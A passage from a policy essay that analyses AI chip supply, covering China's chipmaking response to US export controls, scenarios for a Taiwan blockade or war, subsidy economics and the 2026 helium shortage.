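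Rubber makers could build plants around the 1942 recipe without expecting it to be obsolete in a few years. But TSMC has been introducing a new generation of chip process every two or three years, so a fab designed for the newest process at the start of a crisis could be two generations behind when it opened. Its chips would still work, and its owner could replace some of the machines, but AI developers would want newer chips that do more calculations for the same electricity. If Taiwan could supply those again, the new fab might have to cut its prices or switch to other products.

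Chips' clearest advantage over synthetic rubber or fuel from coal is demand after the crisis. A tyre maker would happily go back to natural rubber, but AI developers would probably want at least as many accelerators after a crisis as before it. If so, new fabs could find customers even after Taiwanese supply returned, and governments would not have to guarantee sales for long. The risk is another glut like the one in 2023.

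Strong demand for AI chips also makes it harder to credit the crisis with the new capacity, because chipmakers in 2026 are already building fabs to meet that demand. In 1941, by contrast, there was almost no market for synthetic rubber at its wartime price, so the government was creating an industry that private companies would not have built.

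## What did China build after losing access to advanced chips?

China is the closest modern example of a country that lost its supply of leading-edge chips and then spent heavily to replace it. The United States restricted sales to Huawei from 2019, and in October 2022 it barred Chinese companies from buying the best AI accelerators and many of the machines for making them. Chinese companies have since expanded their fabs and memory plants and designed better accelerators, and by 2026 they supplied more than half of their home market. But China almost certainly has less compute than it would have had without the controls, and it is unlikely to close that gap before 2030.

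### What the United States cut off

In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, a telecoms company that also designs chips, on a trade blacklist. A year later it moved to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has also kept ASML from selling China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. The 2022 US export controls covered any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025). The United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024. A year later it partly reversed course and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy.

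These controls were much looser than a blockade of Taiwan would be. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the rules. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that such chips would make up 2.7 million of the 4.6 million accelerators in China at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also had warning, and Epoch AI estimates that they stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the ban took effect. Huawei illicitly got nearly three million processor dies from TSMC with the help of a shell company.

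Smugglers also brought finished chips into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total compute, though the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.) So Chinese companies never ran out of foreign chips, and they had less need to build their own than they would have had in a blockade.

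But the controls have no end date, so Chinese chipmakers can hope for years of protected demand. That should make China's response larger and more lasting than the response to a short blockade.

The biggest difference is that the United States also restricted the tools China needed to rebuild. An American or Japanese company that lost its Taiwanese supplier could still order machines from ASML. China's slow progress is therefore a poor guide to how fast other countries could build.

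### Who paid for the response?

The Chinese government was heavily subsidising chip companies years before China lost access to advanced chips. It does this mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys stakes in these companies and has raised money three times.

| Year | Capital | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | Five years before the Huawei blacklist |
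| 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Five months after the blacklist, though fundraising began in 2018 |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Nineteen months after the October 2022 controls |

Only the third round came wholly after the 2022 controls. If it would otherwise have matched the second in size, the controls led to an extra 140 billion yuan, or about $19 billion. If it would have grown by the same percentage as the second round did over the first, the extra is only about 45 billion yuan. Neither figure includes tax breaks, loans from state banks or money from local governments, so the full response could be much larger.

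The government also steers buyers towards Chinese chips. Companies must seek approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). McGuire thinks Beijing blocked imports of the H20 mainly to bargain for something better, but the policy still gives Chinese chipmakers customers.

Some of the growth probably has little to do with the controls. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. That is about as much as the higher estimate of extra state money. Most of CXMT's earnings came from ordinary memory, which is scarce worldwide, so it would probably have had plenty to invest anyway.

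### Fabs, memory and tools

SMIC, China's leading foundry, has expanded without EUV machines. It makes 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by splitting each fine pattern into several exposures, which is slower and ruins more chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. But SMIC's best process fits only half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to hold through 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Huawei accelerator, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC.

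Even so, Huawei's accelerators need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month in SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario. Huawei is shorter of HBM than of processors. CXMT can process about 300,000 memory wafers a month and is building or planning fabs that could take it past 600,000, but almost all of its output so far is ordinary DRAM. In November 2026 it was still sending samples of its best HBM to customers, and those samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

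China is furthest behind in chipmaking tools. A Huawei-backed start-up has built a prototype of an advanced DUV machine, but analysts cited in 田's *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* say it will need several more years to match ASML in volume production. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2031. Earlier forecasts have been too optimistic. CSIS described a Huawei plan to make 5-nanometre chips with EUV by 2026, but SMIC's best mass-production process that year was still 7-nanometre.

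### How much does Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It thinks 750,000 of these will use slower Chinese memory instead of HBM. Huawei says this memory is HBM, but Epoch AI doubts it, partly because the memory seems to sit too far from the processor in a photograph. Another 430,000 depend on HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 depend on HBM smuggled since then.

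Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. Even that number may be too high, because Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. The stockpile should run out in 2026, so Huawei's output in 2027 depends heavily on whether CXMT can make HBM in volume by then.

For China as a whole, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of where the world's new AI compute has gone since 2022. The last row of the table below lists them.

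| Measure | China | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators made in 2026 | Huawei: 1.5 million | Nvidia: 5.9 million | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Their computing power, in H100-equivalents | Huawei: 880,000 | Nvidia: 23 million | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Huawei: 572,000 | Nvidia: 678,000 | IDC, in The Standard, October 2026 |
| Yield of the latest HBM | CXMT: 20–30% | SK Hynix: about 70% | Tom's Hardware, November 2026 |
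| Share of the world's new AI compute since 2022 | China: about 10% | United States: 72% | Epoch AI, in 何, October 2026 |

By these figures, Huawei produces a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much compute. The compute share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. Nvidia's shipments in China are less certain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said its business there fell to zero, while IDC, a market research firm, counted 678,000 chips. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included smuggled chips.

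### The case that the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers

The controls have forced many Chinese AI developers to use chips other than Nvidia's, which they would otherwise have had little reason to do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips passed 50% of the Chinese market in 2026, and Morgan Stanley expects them to reach 86% by 2030. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang complains that Washington has handed Huawei a $50 billion market.

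Those customers can help Huawei improve. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT accelerators in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Developers working at this scale find bugs and bottlenecks, which Huawei can fix in its software and its next chips. Nvidia built much of its lead through this kind of learning by doing, which also helped French cotton spinners. In September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next flagship chip from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year.

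Huawei also works around its weak chips by linking many of them together. It is about to ship a system that links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. At that size Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so performance will depend on how well software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

So far the improvement has mostly helped with running finished models. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

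Huawei's rising market share doesn't by itself show that it is making more chips. IDC reports that Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% in a year, so Huawei's share would have risen even if its output had stayed flat. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a component shortage. The increase helps Huawei's profits but leaves AI developers with fewer chips for their money.

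### The case that they left China short of compute

China's compute has grown since 2022, but other countries' has grown faster. The American share of new AI compute was between 60% and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024 and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

McGuire writes that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls. Since 2022 it has received only about 10% of the world's new AI compute, including chips it made itself. If China had kept its old share without the controls, it would have received at least twice as much, by a rough estimate.

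That probably overstates the loss somewhat, because American spending on AI has boomed and China's share might have fallen anyway. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones do. McGuire attributes this gap mainly to the controls, since companies have little reason to build data centers without chips to put in them. But Chinese AI companies also have less money. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

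China has less compute than the United States, but its AI is not yet much worse. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models only about six months behind the American ones, even though it thinks the United States has 16 times as much AI computing power. The Epoch AI shares imply a ratio closer to seven. Chinese developers have learned to do more with each chip, much as companies learned to save energy after the oil shocks. CSIS argues that the national total matters less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading developer. It thinks China can already match today's largest American training clusters, but not the clusters of millions of chips that developers may need by 2030.

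### What each side expects by 2030

Huawei's compute relative to Nvidia's is a better test of whether the controls backfired than Chinese chipmakers' share of the Chinese market, since both sides can expect them to take over most of that market. People who think the controls backfired seldom forecast that ratio, so the middle column below shows what it would need to be to support their view.

| Year | If Chinese industry is catching up | If it is falling behind |
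|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Huawei replaces its HBM stockpile with Chinese memory and stays near 4% of Nvidia's compute | Huawei falls to 1–2% (McGuire) |
| 2028 | CXMT's yields approach SK Hynix's and Huawei's share rises well above 4% | Huawei makes about 1% using only Chinese HBM (Epoch AI) |
| 2030 | Developers train leading models on Huawei chips, and its share is above 10% | Huawei's chips are still three to four years behind Nvidia's (Epoch AI) |

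More memory alone would not let Huawei match Nvidia's compute production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same two years, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so the overall gap would only halve, from about 200 times to 100. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

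To make up for the lost imports, Chinese chipmakers would have to produce a fifth as much compute as Nvidia, assuming China would otherwise have kept buying a fifth of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The next four Chinese chipmakers together ship about two-thirds as many accelerators as Huawei, so China's total could exceed a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output. But Nvidia will presumably make much more in 2030 than in 2028, so China could replace the lost imports by 2030 only if the optimistic scenario held and Nvidia's growth paused for a long time.

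After 2030 the outcome is harder to predict. Huawei plans to fit more transistors into each chip without EUV by stacking one layer of circuits on top of another. It has started with phone chips and expects its first stacked accelerator in 2030, but Nvidia expects to start selling stacked chips in 2028, made with a much finer process.

*China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports a more optimistic forecast from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who expects China's share to rise from 21% to 30%. His forecast covers computing capacity in general, so it could be right even if China's share of AI compute keeps falling.

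Imports could also distort the comparison. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute in a single year than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. China's total compute would jump, but Huawei would lose some of its protected demand. Only the output of Chinese-made chips shows whether China's chip industry is catching up.

### Does Chinese production add to the world's compute?

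Within China, most of the new chips have replaced imports. IDC's growth rates imply that accelerator shipments in China rose from about 1.9 million in the first half of 2025 to 2.0 million a year later. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 while other suppliers' rose by about 640,000, so about five in six of the extra chips only made up for missing Nvidia ones. The replacements may have added computing power, because Huawei's 950 chips have about half the computing power of an H100, while the H20s that Nvidia used to sell in China have less than a sixth.

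A Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia chip in China can still add to the world's total, because Nvidia has no trouble selling its chips elsewhere. McGuire says Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand.

Not all of Huawei's chips add to the global supply, though, because other chip designers could have used the capacity that made its Samsung HBM and TSMC dies. Excluding accelerators that rely on foreign memory leaves about 990,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. At half an H100 each, they add about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

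Even 2% is probably more than the controls added. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, before the blacklist, and China would have kept subsidising chip production anyway. With EUV machines, SMIC could have made better chips for the same money. Huawei would also have ordered chips from TSMC, which might have built more fabs to supply it. The controls have moved compute from China to the United States, but they may not have increased the world's total.

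## What would follow a crisis over Taiwan, and how fast could lost output be replaced?

China lost access to foreign chips gradually and never completely, whereas a crisis over Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of AI accelerators within weeks. What governments built afterwards, and whether it added to the world's capacity, would depend mainly on what happened to Taiwan's fabs. The argument that a crisis could speed up AI in the long run best fits a blockade that lasts for months and leaves the fabs intact. Even then, some of the public money would only replace investment that TSMC could no longer afford. If a war destroyed the fabs, new ones elsewhere would take years just to replace the lost output, though production of AI chips could recover sooner than that of chips in general.

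### A quarantine of weeks

China could declare the waters and airspace around Taiwan subject to Chinese customs inspections. Bloomberg Economics, which modelled several scenarios for the Taiwan Strait, thinks Chinese ships might then stop only some vessels, and some planes might have to land in China before flying on to Taiwan.

Taiwan's fabs could keep running as long as fuel, gases and chemicals kept arriving. Finished chips would pile up on the island and ship once the inspections ended. A six-week halt to all exports would delay about 12% of a year's shipments, but few of those chips would be lost.

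This case supports the argument well because AI would lose so little at the start. Government budgets would be intact, toolmakers would be working normally and TSMC would still be earning record profits. If such a scare led to a second CHIPS Act, even a little extra capacity could leave AI with more compute in the end.

But a short scare might not produce a second CHIPS Act. The 2021 shortage lasted about two years, and Congress still approved the first act's funding only after the worst had passed. Taiwan might not cooperate either. The think tank CNAS ran a strategy game in which TSMC lost two months of production, and concluded that Taiwan would be unenthusiastic about moving its most advanced chipmaking abroad, because having it at home gives the island some security (Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*).

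A rush to build elsewhere could also make a second crisis more likely. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that cutting off Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States less once TSMC's foreign fabs can work independently. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would therefore have a reason to act before those fabs were ready.

### A blockade of months

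A full blockade would stop chips from leaving Taiwan and could stop supplies from getting in. Bloomberg Economics expects buyers to use up their chip inventories within weeks. It estimates the world would lose 62% of its supply of the most advanced processors and 31% of its supply of older ones.

Other estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips are much higher, partly because they use different definitions of "advanced". According to an industry study that Tom's Hardware covered in 2021, Taiwan had 92% of the world's chipmaking capacity below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 8%. The loss of AI accelerators would be closer to 92%, since TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan.

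If the fabs survived, exports could resume after the blockade, though Bloomberg Economics thinks this could take months. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because TSMC needs about three months to turn a blank wafer into a finished accelerator. If the fabs stood idle for six months and then returned to full output at a steady pace over the next four, they would lose the equivalent of eight months' production.

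Governments would have a strong motive to pay for fabs elsewhere, but TSMC, the company best able to build them, would be short of money. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and planned to invest $60–64 billion over the year. That one-year budget is larger than the CHIPS Act's $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. A blockade would cut off most of the revenue that funds it, so TSMC might have to halt construction in Arizona just when the United States most wanted those fabs. Customers could pay in advance, and governments could lend TSMC the rest. But the first tens of billions of dollars would only keep existing projects going, and those fabs would have been built without a crisis.

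### Permanent loss of the fabs

Even accurate missile strikes could damage fabs, because many of Taiwan's military targets are near its industrial centres. Taiwan could also disable the fabs to keep China from using them. Yadav and Reason, who studied Taiwan's options in an invasion, think quiet sabotage of key equipment is more credible than blowing the fabs up.

China might also capture the fabs in working order, which the Baker Institute (2024) treats separately from war damage or an embargo. The United States would then lose its supply, though global capacity might survive. But Yadav and Reason doubt that captured fabs could stay at the leading edge for long without ASML. ASML's machines need constant attention and might not run well for even a day without skilled staff.

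If Taiwan's fabs were lost, governments would probably spend whatever they could to replace them, but they would also be dealing with a war or its aftermath, and AI might not be their first priority. Kannan and Feldgoise note that a single Javelin anti-tank missile contains at least 250 chips. A government short of missiles might reserve the surviving fabs for weapons, or subsidise mature-node chips.

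| | Quarantine of weeks | Blockade of months | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Some or all exports | All exports, then probably the fabs | Taiwanese production, or Western access to it |
| What resumes | Exports, within weeks | Exports, after a few months | Nothing in Taiwan for years |
| Motive for state investment | Moderate and likely to fade | Very strong while it lasts | Overwhelming |
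| Means | Good | Money available, but TSMC is short of cash | Too few machines and engineers |
| World capacity after new fabs open | Slightly higher, if governments act | Possibly higher | Lower for years |

### Why companies build too little spare capacity

Companies don't build enough redundant capacity themselves, because a company that builds a spare fab bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Governments might have to fund the rest, and it might take a crisis to get them to do so.

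Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spare fab costs a foundry 10 units a year and that the chance of a cutoff is 5% a year. In a cutoff, the fab would earn the foundry 100 units, and customers and other businesses would gain another 300. The foundry can expect to earn only 5 units a year from the fab, which is less than it costs, so it won't build one. But the expected benefit to everyone, including the foundry, is 20 units a year. A subsidy of a little over 5 units a year would get the fab built and leave the economy better off on average.

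A subsidy isn't always justified, though. Suppose the spare fab would earn 250 units in a cutoff, mostly from orders that rivals' spare fabs could have filled, while the economy as a whole would gain only 150. The foundry expects to earn 12.5 units a year on average, so it builds without a subsidy, even though the economy's expected gain is only 7.5. Companies would then build too much spare capacity, and a subsidy would make this worse.

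The case for a subsidy is also weaker if foundries can charge very high prices in a shortage, because they then collect more of the benefit of preparing for one. But foundries may expect governments to cap prices or ration chips in an emergency, which would give them less reason to prepare.

Companies that design chips also have little reason to pay for a safer supply. A designer that uses more expensive American fabs is at a disadvantage in every year without a crisis. If a blockade comes, a designer that relied on Taiwan loses its supply at the same time as many of its competitors, so investors may not blame it for being unprepared.

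For AI chips, at least, the extra cost is small. Processor dies make up about 14% of what the large AI chip designers spend on components, so paying 50% more for dies would raise component costs by 7%. In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells a GPU for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. Dies from a more expensive fab would add about $700, or under 2% of the price. Nvidia could easily afford this, but would have more trouble finding enough American fabs and packaging plants.

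In July 2023, intelligence officials briefed the heads of several American companies on the danger to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware. Apple's Tim Cook said afterward that he slept "with one eye open". But early in 2026 TechSpot reported that the large technology companies had for years left their supply chains mostly unchanged. They made more changes after the government threatened tariffs. Nvidia committed to buying chips from Arizona and agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and Apple became a major customer of TSMC's Arizona fabs.

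The government's plan for carrying out the CHIPS Act encouraged companies to commit to buying fixed quantities of chips in advance, but Kannan and Feldgoise doubted that encouragement alone would change what companies did.

Even a real shortage may not make buyers more careful about the next one. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan's chipmakers got 46% of their imports of rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2021 and nearly 88% in 2025. In the four years after the chip shortage, while governments were spending billions to make chip supplies safer, the most important chipmakers came to depend much more on one country for a gas they can't do without.

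### Would a crisis change this?

A blockade would make it much harder for companies to ignore the risk. It would also cause a recession, but governments could probably still afford new fabs. Replacing Taiwan's foundries would cost about $350 billion, according to an industry estimate from 2021. Even if the United States paid for all of it, the cost would be a little over 1% of one year's GDP, less than half the 3.2% that Bloomberg Economics expects the country to lose in a year-long blockade.

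Private investment is a bigger worry than public budgets. Bloomberg Economics warns that American financial markets depend heavily on optimism about AI, and that losing Taiwan's fabs could cause a crash and a slump in investment. If AI developers lost their investors, they would order fewer accelerators when Taiwan reopened. New fabs could then open during a glut, as they might have in 2023.

Political attention would have to last longer than the crisis, because a leading-edge fab in the United States takes nearly five years to build, longer than a presidential term. Kannan and Feldgoise add that one round of funding isn't enough. Congress would probably have to invest repeatedly to keep American fabs at the leading edge as the technology advances.

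How the crisis ends would also affect whether subsidies continue. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Taiwan's chips could be bargained over in a settlement, with the United States loosening its export controls or giving China access to TSMC's technology. Governments would be more likely to keep paying subsidies if the settlement seemed fragile, because one that seemed durable would reduce the fear that had been driving the spending.

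### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran in 2026 is a small test of how chipmakers and governments react to a supply shock. The Strait of Hormuz closed at the end of February, and in March Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that produces about a third of the world's helium. Epoch AI predicted in April that chipmakers would probably outbid other buyers and keep running even through a long closure, and that electricity prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten the fabs.

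CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that the strait was still effectively closed seven months after the strikes. The spot price of helium had tripled, and Qatar expected to need at least three years to fully restore Ras Laffan. China then worsened the shortage by temporarily banning helium exports, according to Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*. Newer chips are more exposed because, by one consultant's figures, a 2-nanometre wafer takes 24 to 30 times as much helium as a 45-nanometre one.

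Epoch AI's prediction has held up well so far. TSMC's third-quarter profit rose 68.7% from a year earlier, a record for the sixth quarter in a row, according to *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (The Straits Times, 2026). Exame reports that TSMC also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to about 44%. Higher prices may explain some of this, but TSMC could hardly have grown so fast with its fabs idle. In November, chemistry professor Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

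Smaller buyers had more trouble. CBS News reports that a University of Chicago laboratory's supplier offered it half the helium it had used the year before. One of the three suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, rationed deliveries, though the company still planned to double its production.

Chipmakers could outbid other buyers for helium because they use only about a fifth of the world's supply. After the loss of Qatar's third, the remaining supply was still more than three times what they needed. Supply shifted from Qatar to the United States, whose helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began (Yu 2026, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*). This new supply is also vulnerable, because most American helium comes from a single site in Wyoming.

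Helium from Wyoming works just as well as helium from Qatar, but a chip designer can't switch foundries as easily because it designs its processors for one foundry's process. Chipmakers' success in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI developers could cope with losing Taiwan.

The test is more useful as evidence about governments. There is little sign so far that the strait's closure led any government to spend more on chip resilience. In October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, but the listing doesn't fund any chip production. The government had sold its own helium reserve in 2024, after lawmakers decided to cut spending. A private company plans a new helium plant in Wyoming. TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona in July, while the strait was closed, but AI demand and tariffs explain the promise much better than helium does.

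This makes sense, since chips kept coming and politicians had little to respond to. But it means that only a large crisis could help AI in the long run, because the industry can absorb a modest shock without governments having a reason to pay for new fabs. A shock large enough to make them pay would also deprive AI developers of a lot of compute.

### Could governments buy compute instead?

Governments could also pay for compute directly, by building data centers or keeping a reserve of chips.

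During a cutoff, a new data center would have no chips to put in it. If a government bought the few accelerators still available, private developers would go without. Government spending could do more good after the crisis. A government that promised to buy a fixed number of accelerators each year would give new fabs a guaranteed customer, much as the US government did for synthetic rubber plants after 1945. The promise would add compute only if chipmakers built more as a result.

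A crisis can also reduce public spending on compute. State-owned investment funds in the Gulf are an important source of AI funding. During the war, Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data center being built for OpenAI. Epoch AI thought the loss of oil revenue could interrupt Gulf investment, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said in March that they didn't plan to change their investment strategies.

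A chip reserve has to exist before the crisis, because filling it when accelerators are already scarce would take them away from AI developers. But stored accelerators would lose much of their value within a few years as better ones came out. HBM may be better to store. China's stockpile of it kept Huawei supplied for more than a year after the American ban, though newer accelerators tend to need newer memory. A government could also own a data center, let researchers use it in normal times, and take it over in an emergency, so that the chips would be useful while they aged.

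Reserves are easy to cut from a budget in years without a shortage. The United States, for example, gave up its helium reserve two years before it would have been useful.

### What would limit rebuilding?

The Stimson Center describes ASML as the only source of the lithography machines that leading-edge fabs need. Yadav and Reason, citing a 2022 source, say that TSMC owned half of all ASML machines. If a war destroyed most of those machines, ASML would have to replace nearly half of everything it had sold.

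Suppose, for illustration, that ASML makes a fifth as many machines each year as its customers already own. Replacing half of the machines in use would take its entire output for two and a half years, and no other customer could expand in the meantime. ASML could, however, send the machines Taiwan had ordered to other countries.

The same limit would apply after a blockade. A machine that ASML sent to Arizona during the blockade could not go into TSMC's next fab in Taiwan, so new fabs would add to the world's capacity only if ASML and the other toolmakers made more machines. Public money could help them do that, so a subsidy for toolmakers might add more capacity than another subsidy for fabs.

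A finished fab is of little use until its engineers have learned to make chips with few defects. If only 30% of a foundry's dies work instead of 70%, it gets fewer than half as many working chips from the same wafers. TSMC relied on engineers from Taiwan to start up its Arizona fab. In a war, many such engineers might be unable or unwilling to leave Taiwan. Yadav and Reason consider an organised evacuation unlikely, partly because someone would have to know in advance which employees were irreplaceable.

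Fabs outside Taiwan use Taiwanese materials, and almost all fabs rely on Japanese ones. Kannan and Feldgoise report that Japanese companies make 56% of the world's silicon wafers and 90% of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. A blockade of Taiwan alone would leave Japan's exports largely intact, but in its war scenario Bloomberg Economics assumes damage to ports in Japan and South Korea as well.

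TSMC still does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, mainly because of packaging and research.

Most HBM comes from South Korea, so the fabs that make it could keep running through a blockade of Taiwan. There would be few processors to attach the memory to, so its makers could store some of it or switch to other kinds of memory. Stored HBM would help accelerator production recover. In a wider war, shipping from South Korea could stop too.

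Electricity would be a smaller obstacle, though new fabs would need good grid connections. According to Epoch AI, TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, which works out to an average of just under 3 gigawatts. Stargate UAE, a single data center, is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts eventually.

### How long would it take to replace Taiwan?

Published estimates range from less than two years to fifteen. They differ so much largely because they answer different questions.

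| Estimate | What it covers | What it seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Other companies catch up with TSMC | Technology is the main obstacle |
| At least 3 years and $350 billion | New foundries with as much capacity as Taiwan's | Money can buy enough machines and staff |
| Longer than "several years" | All Taiwan-made chips | The industry is too complex to copy quickly |
| Ten to fifteen years | Taiwan's chip industry and its expertise | Most of Taiwan's engineers are unavailable |

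The 20-month figure comes from a report that *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites without giving its assumptions. The essay describes it as the time other firms would need to catch up to TSMC. Even if Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's technology in that time, they would still need far more fabs to match its output.

The estimate that replacing Taiwan's lost output would take three years and $350 billion is usually credited to the 2021 industry study on the concentration of chipmaking. The cost looks plausible, since $350 billion would buy 10 to 14 leading-edge fabs at $25–35 billion each, about as many as TSMC plans to eventually build in Arizona.

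The three-year estimate looks too optimistic. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to production, even though Taiwan's engineers and suppliers were available throughout. Replacing Taiwan would mean building a dozen or more such fabs at once, and the same toolmakers would have to supply all of them. Governments could speed this up by waiving permits and paying for round-the-clock construction, as the United States did for synthetic rubber. Putting up empty fab buildings before the crisis would help even more.

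*U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors*, a report by the US-Taiwan Business Council, a trade group, says it would be "nearly impossible" to replace Taiwan-made chips over several years, although new fabs elsewhere could reduce some of the damage. It doesn't estimate how many years replacement would take.

The longest estimates come from a 2022 discussion, which *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also cites. It predicted that world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years", because new fabs would take several years to build and, without Taiwanese engineers, their owners would then have to relearn how to run them. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Economics' figures, which put 38% of the most advanced capacity and 69% of the older capacity outside Taiwan. Production could fall that far only if most of those fabs also stopped,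 perhaps because they couldn't get Taiwanese materials.

Arizona's progress since 2022 makes the longest estimates less likely. TSMC has shown that it can make leading-edge chips profitably outside Taiwan, and some of its suppliers have followed it to Arizona. Several thousand people now work at the site, so some of the know-how would survive the loss of Taiwan. But capacity there has grown slowly in peacetime. Hunt estimated in 2022 that $23 billion in incentives could get the United States enough leading-edge processor capacity to meet all its demand through about 2027. The government has since set aside about that much, but American companies still get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan.

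AI developers wouldn't have to wait for the whole industry to recover, because they need only a small share of the world's advanced wafers. By the earlier estimate, a single large fab devoted to processor dies could make enough for almost as many accelerators as Nvidia will make in 2026. Once TSMC's second Arizona fab is running, the two fabs there might be able to supply most of those dies, if the government gave AI priority over phones and computers.

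Packaging would then be the main bottleneck. If Taiwan's plants were lost in 2028, for example, the recovery of AI chip production would depend on how much packaging capacity the United States, South Korea and Japan had already built and how quickly they could add more. A reasonable guess is that accelerator production could return to its earlier level in three to five years if enough Taiwanese engineers got out and the surviving fabs could still get materials. Without those engineers or materials, it could take much longer.

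## Could later gains in compute outweigh the early loss?

Later gains could outweigh the early loss, but probably only if the crisis interrupts chip production without slowing the industry's growth. AI compute is growing so fast that the chips lost in one bad year would soon be a small share of the total. For the same reason, losing a few months of growth would reduce later compute by more than most subsidy programmes could add back.

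### A simple model of the crossover

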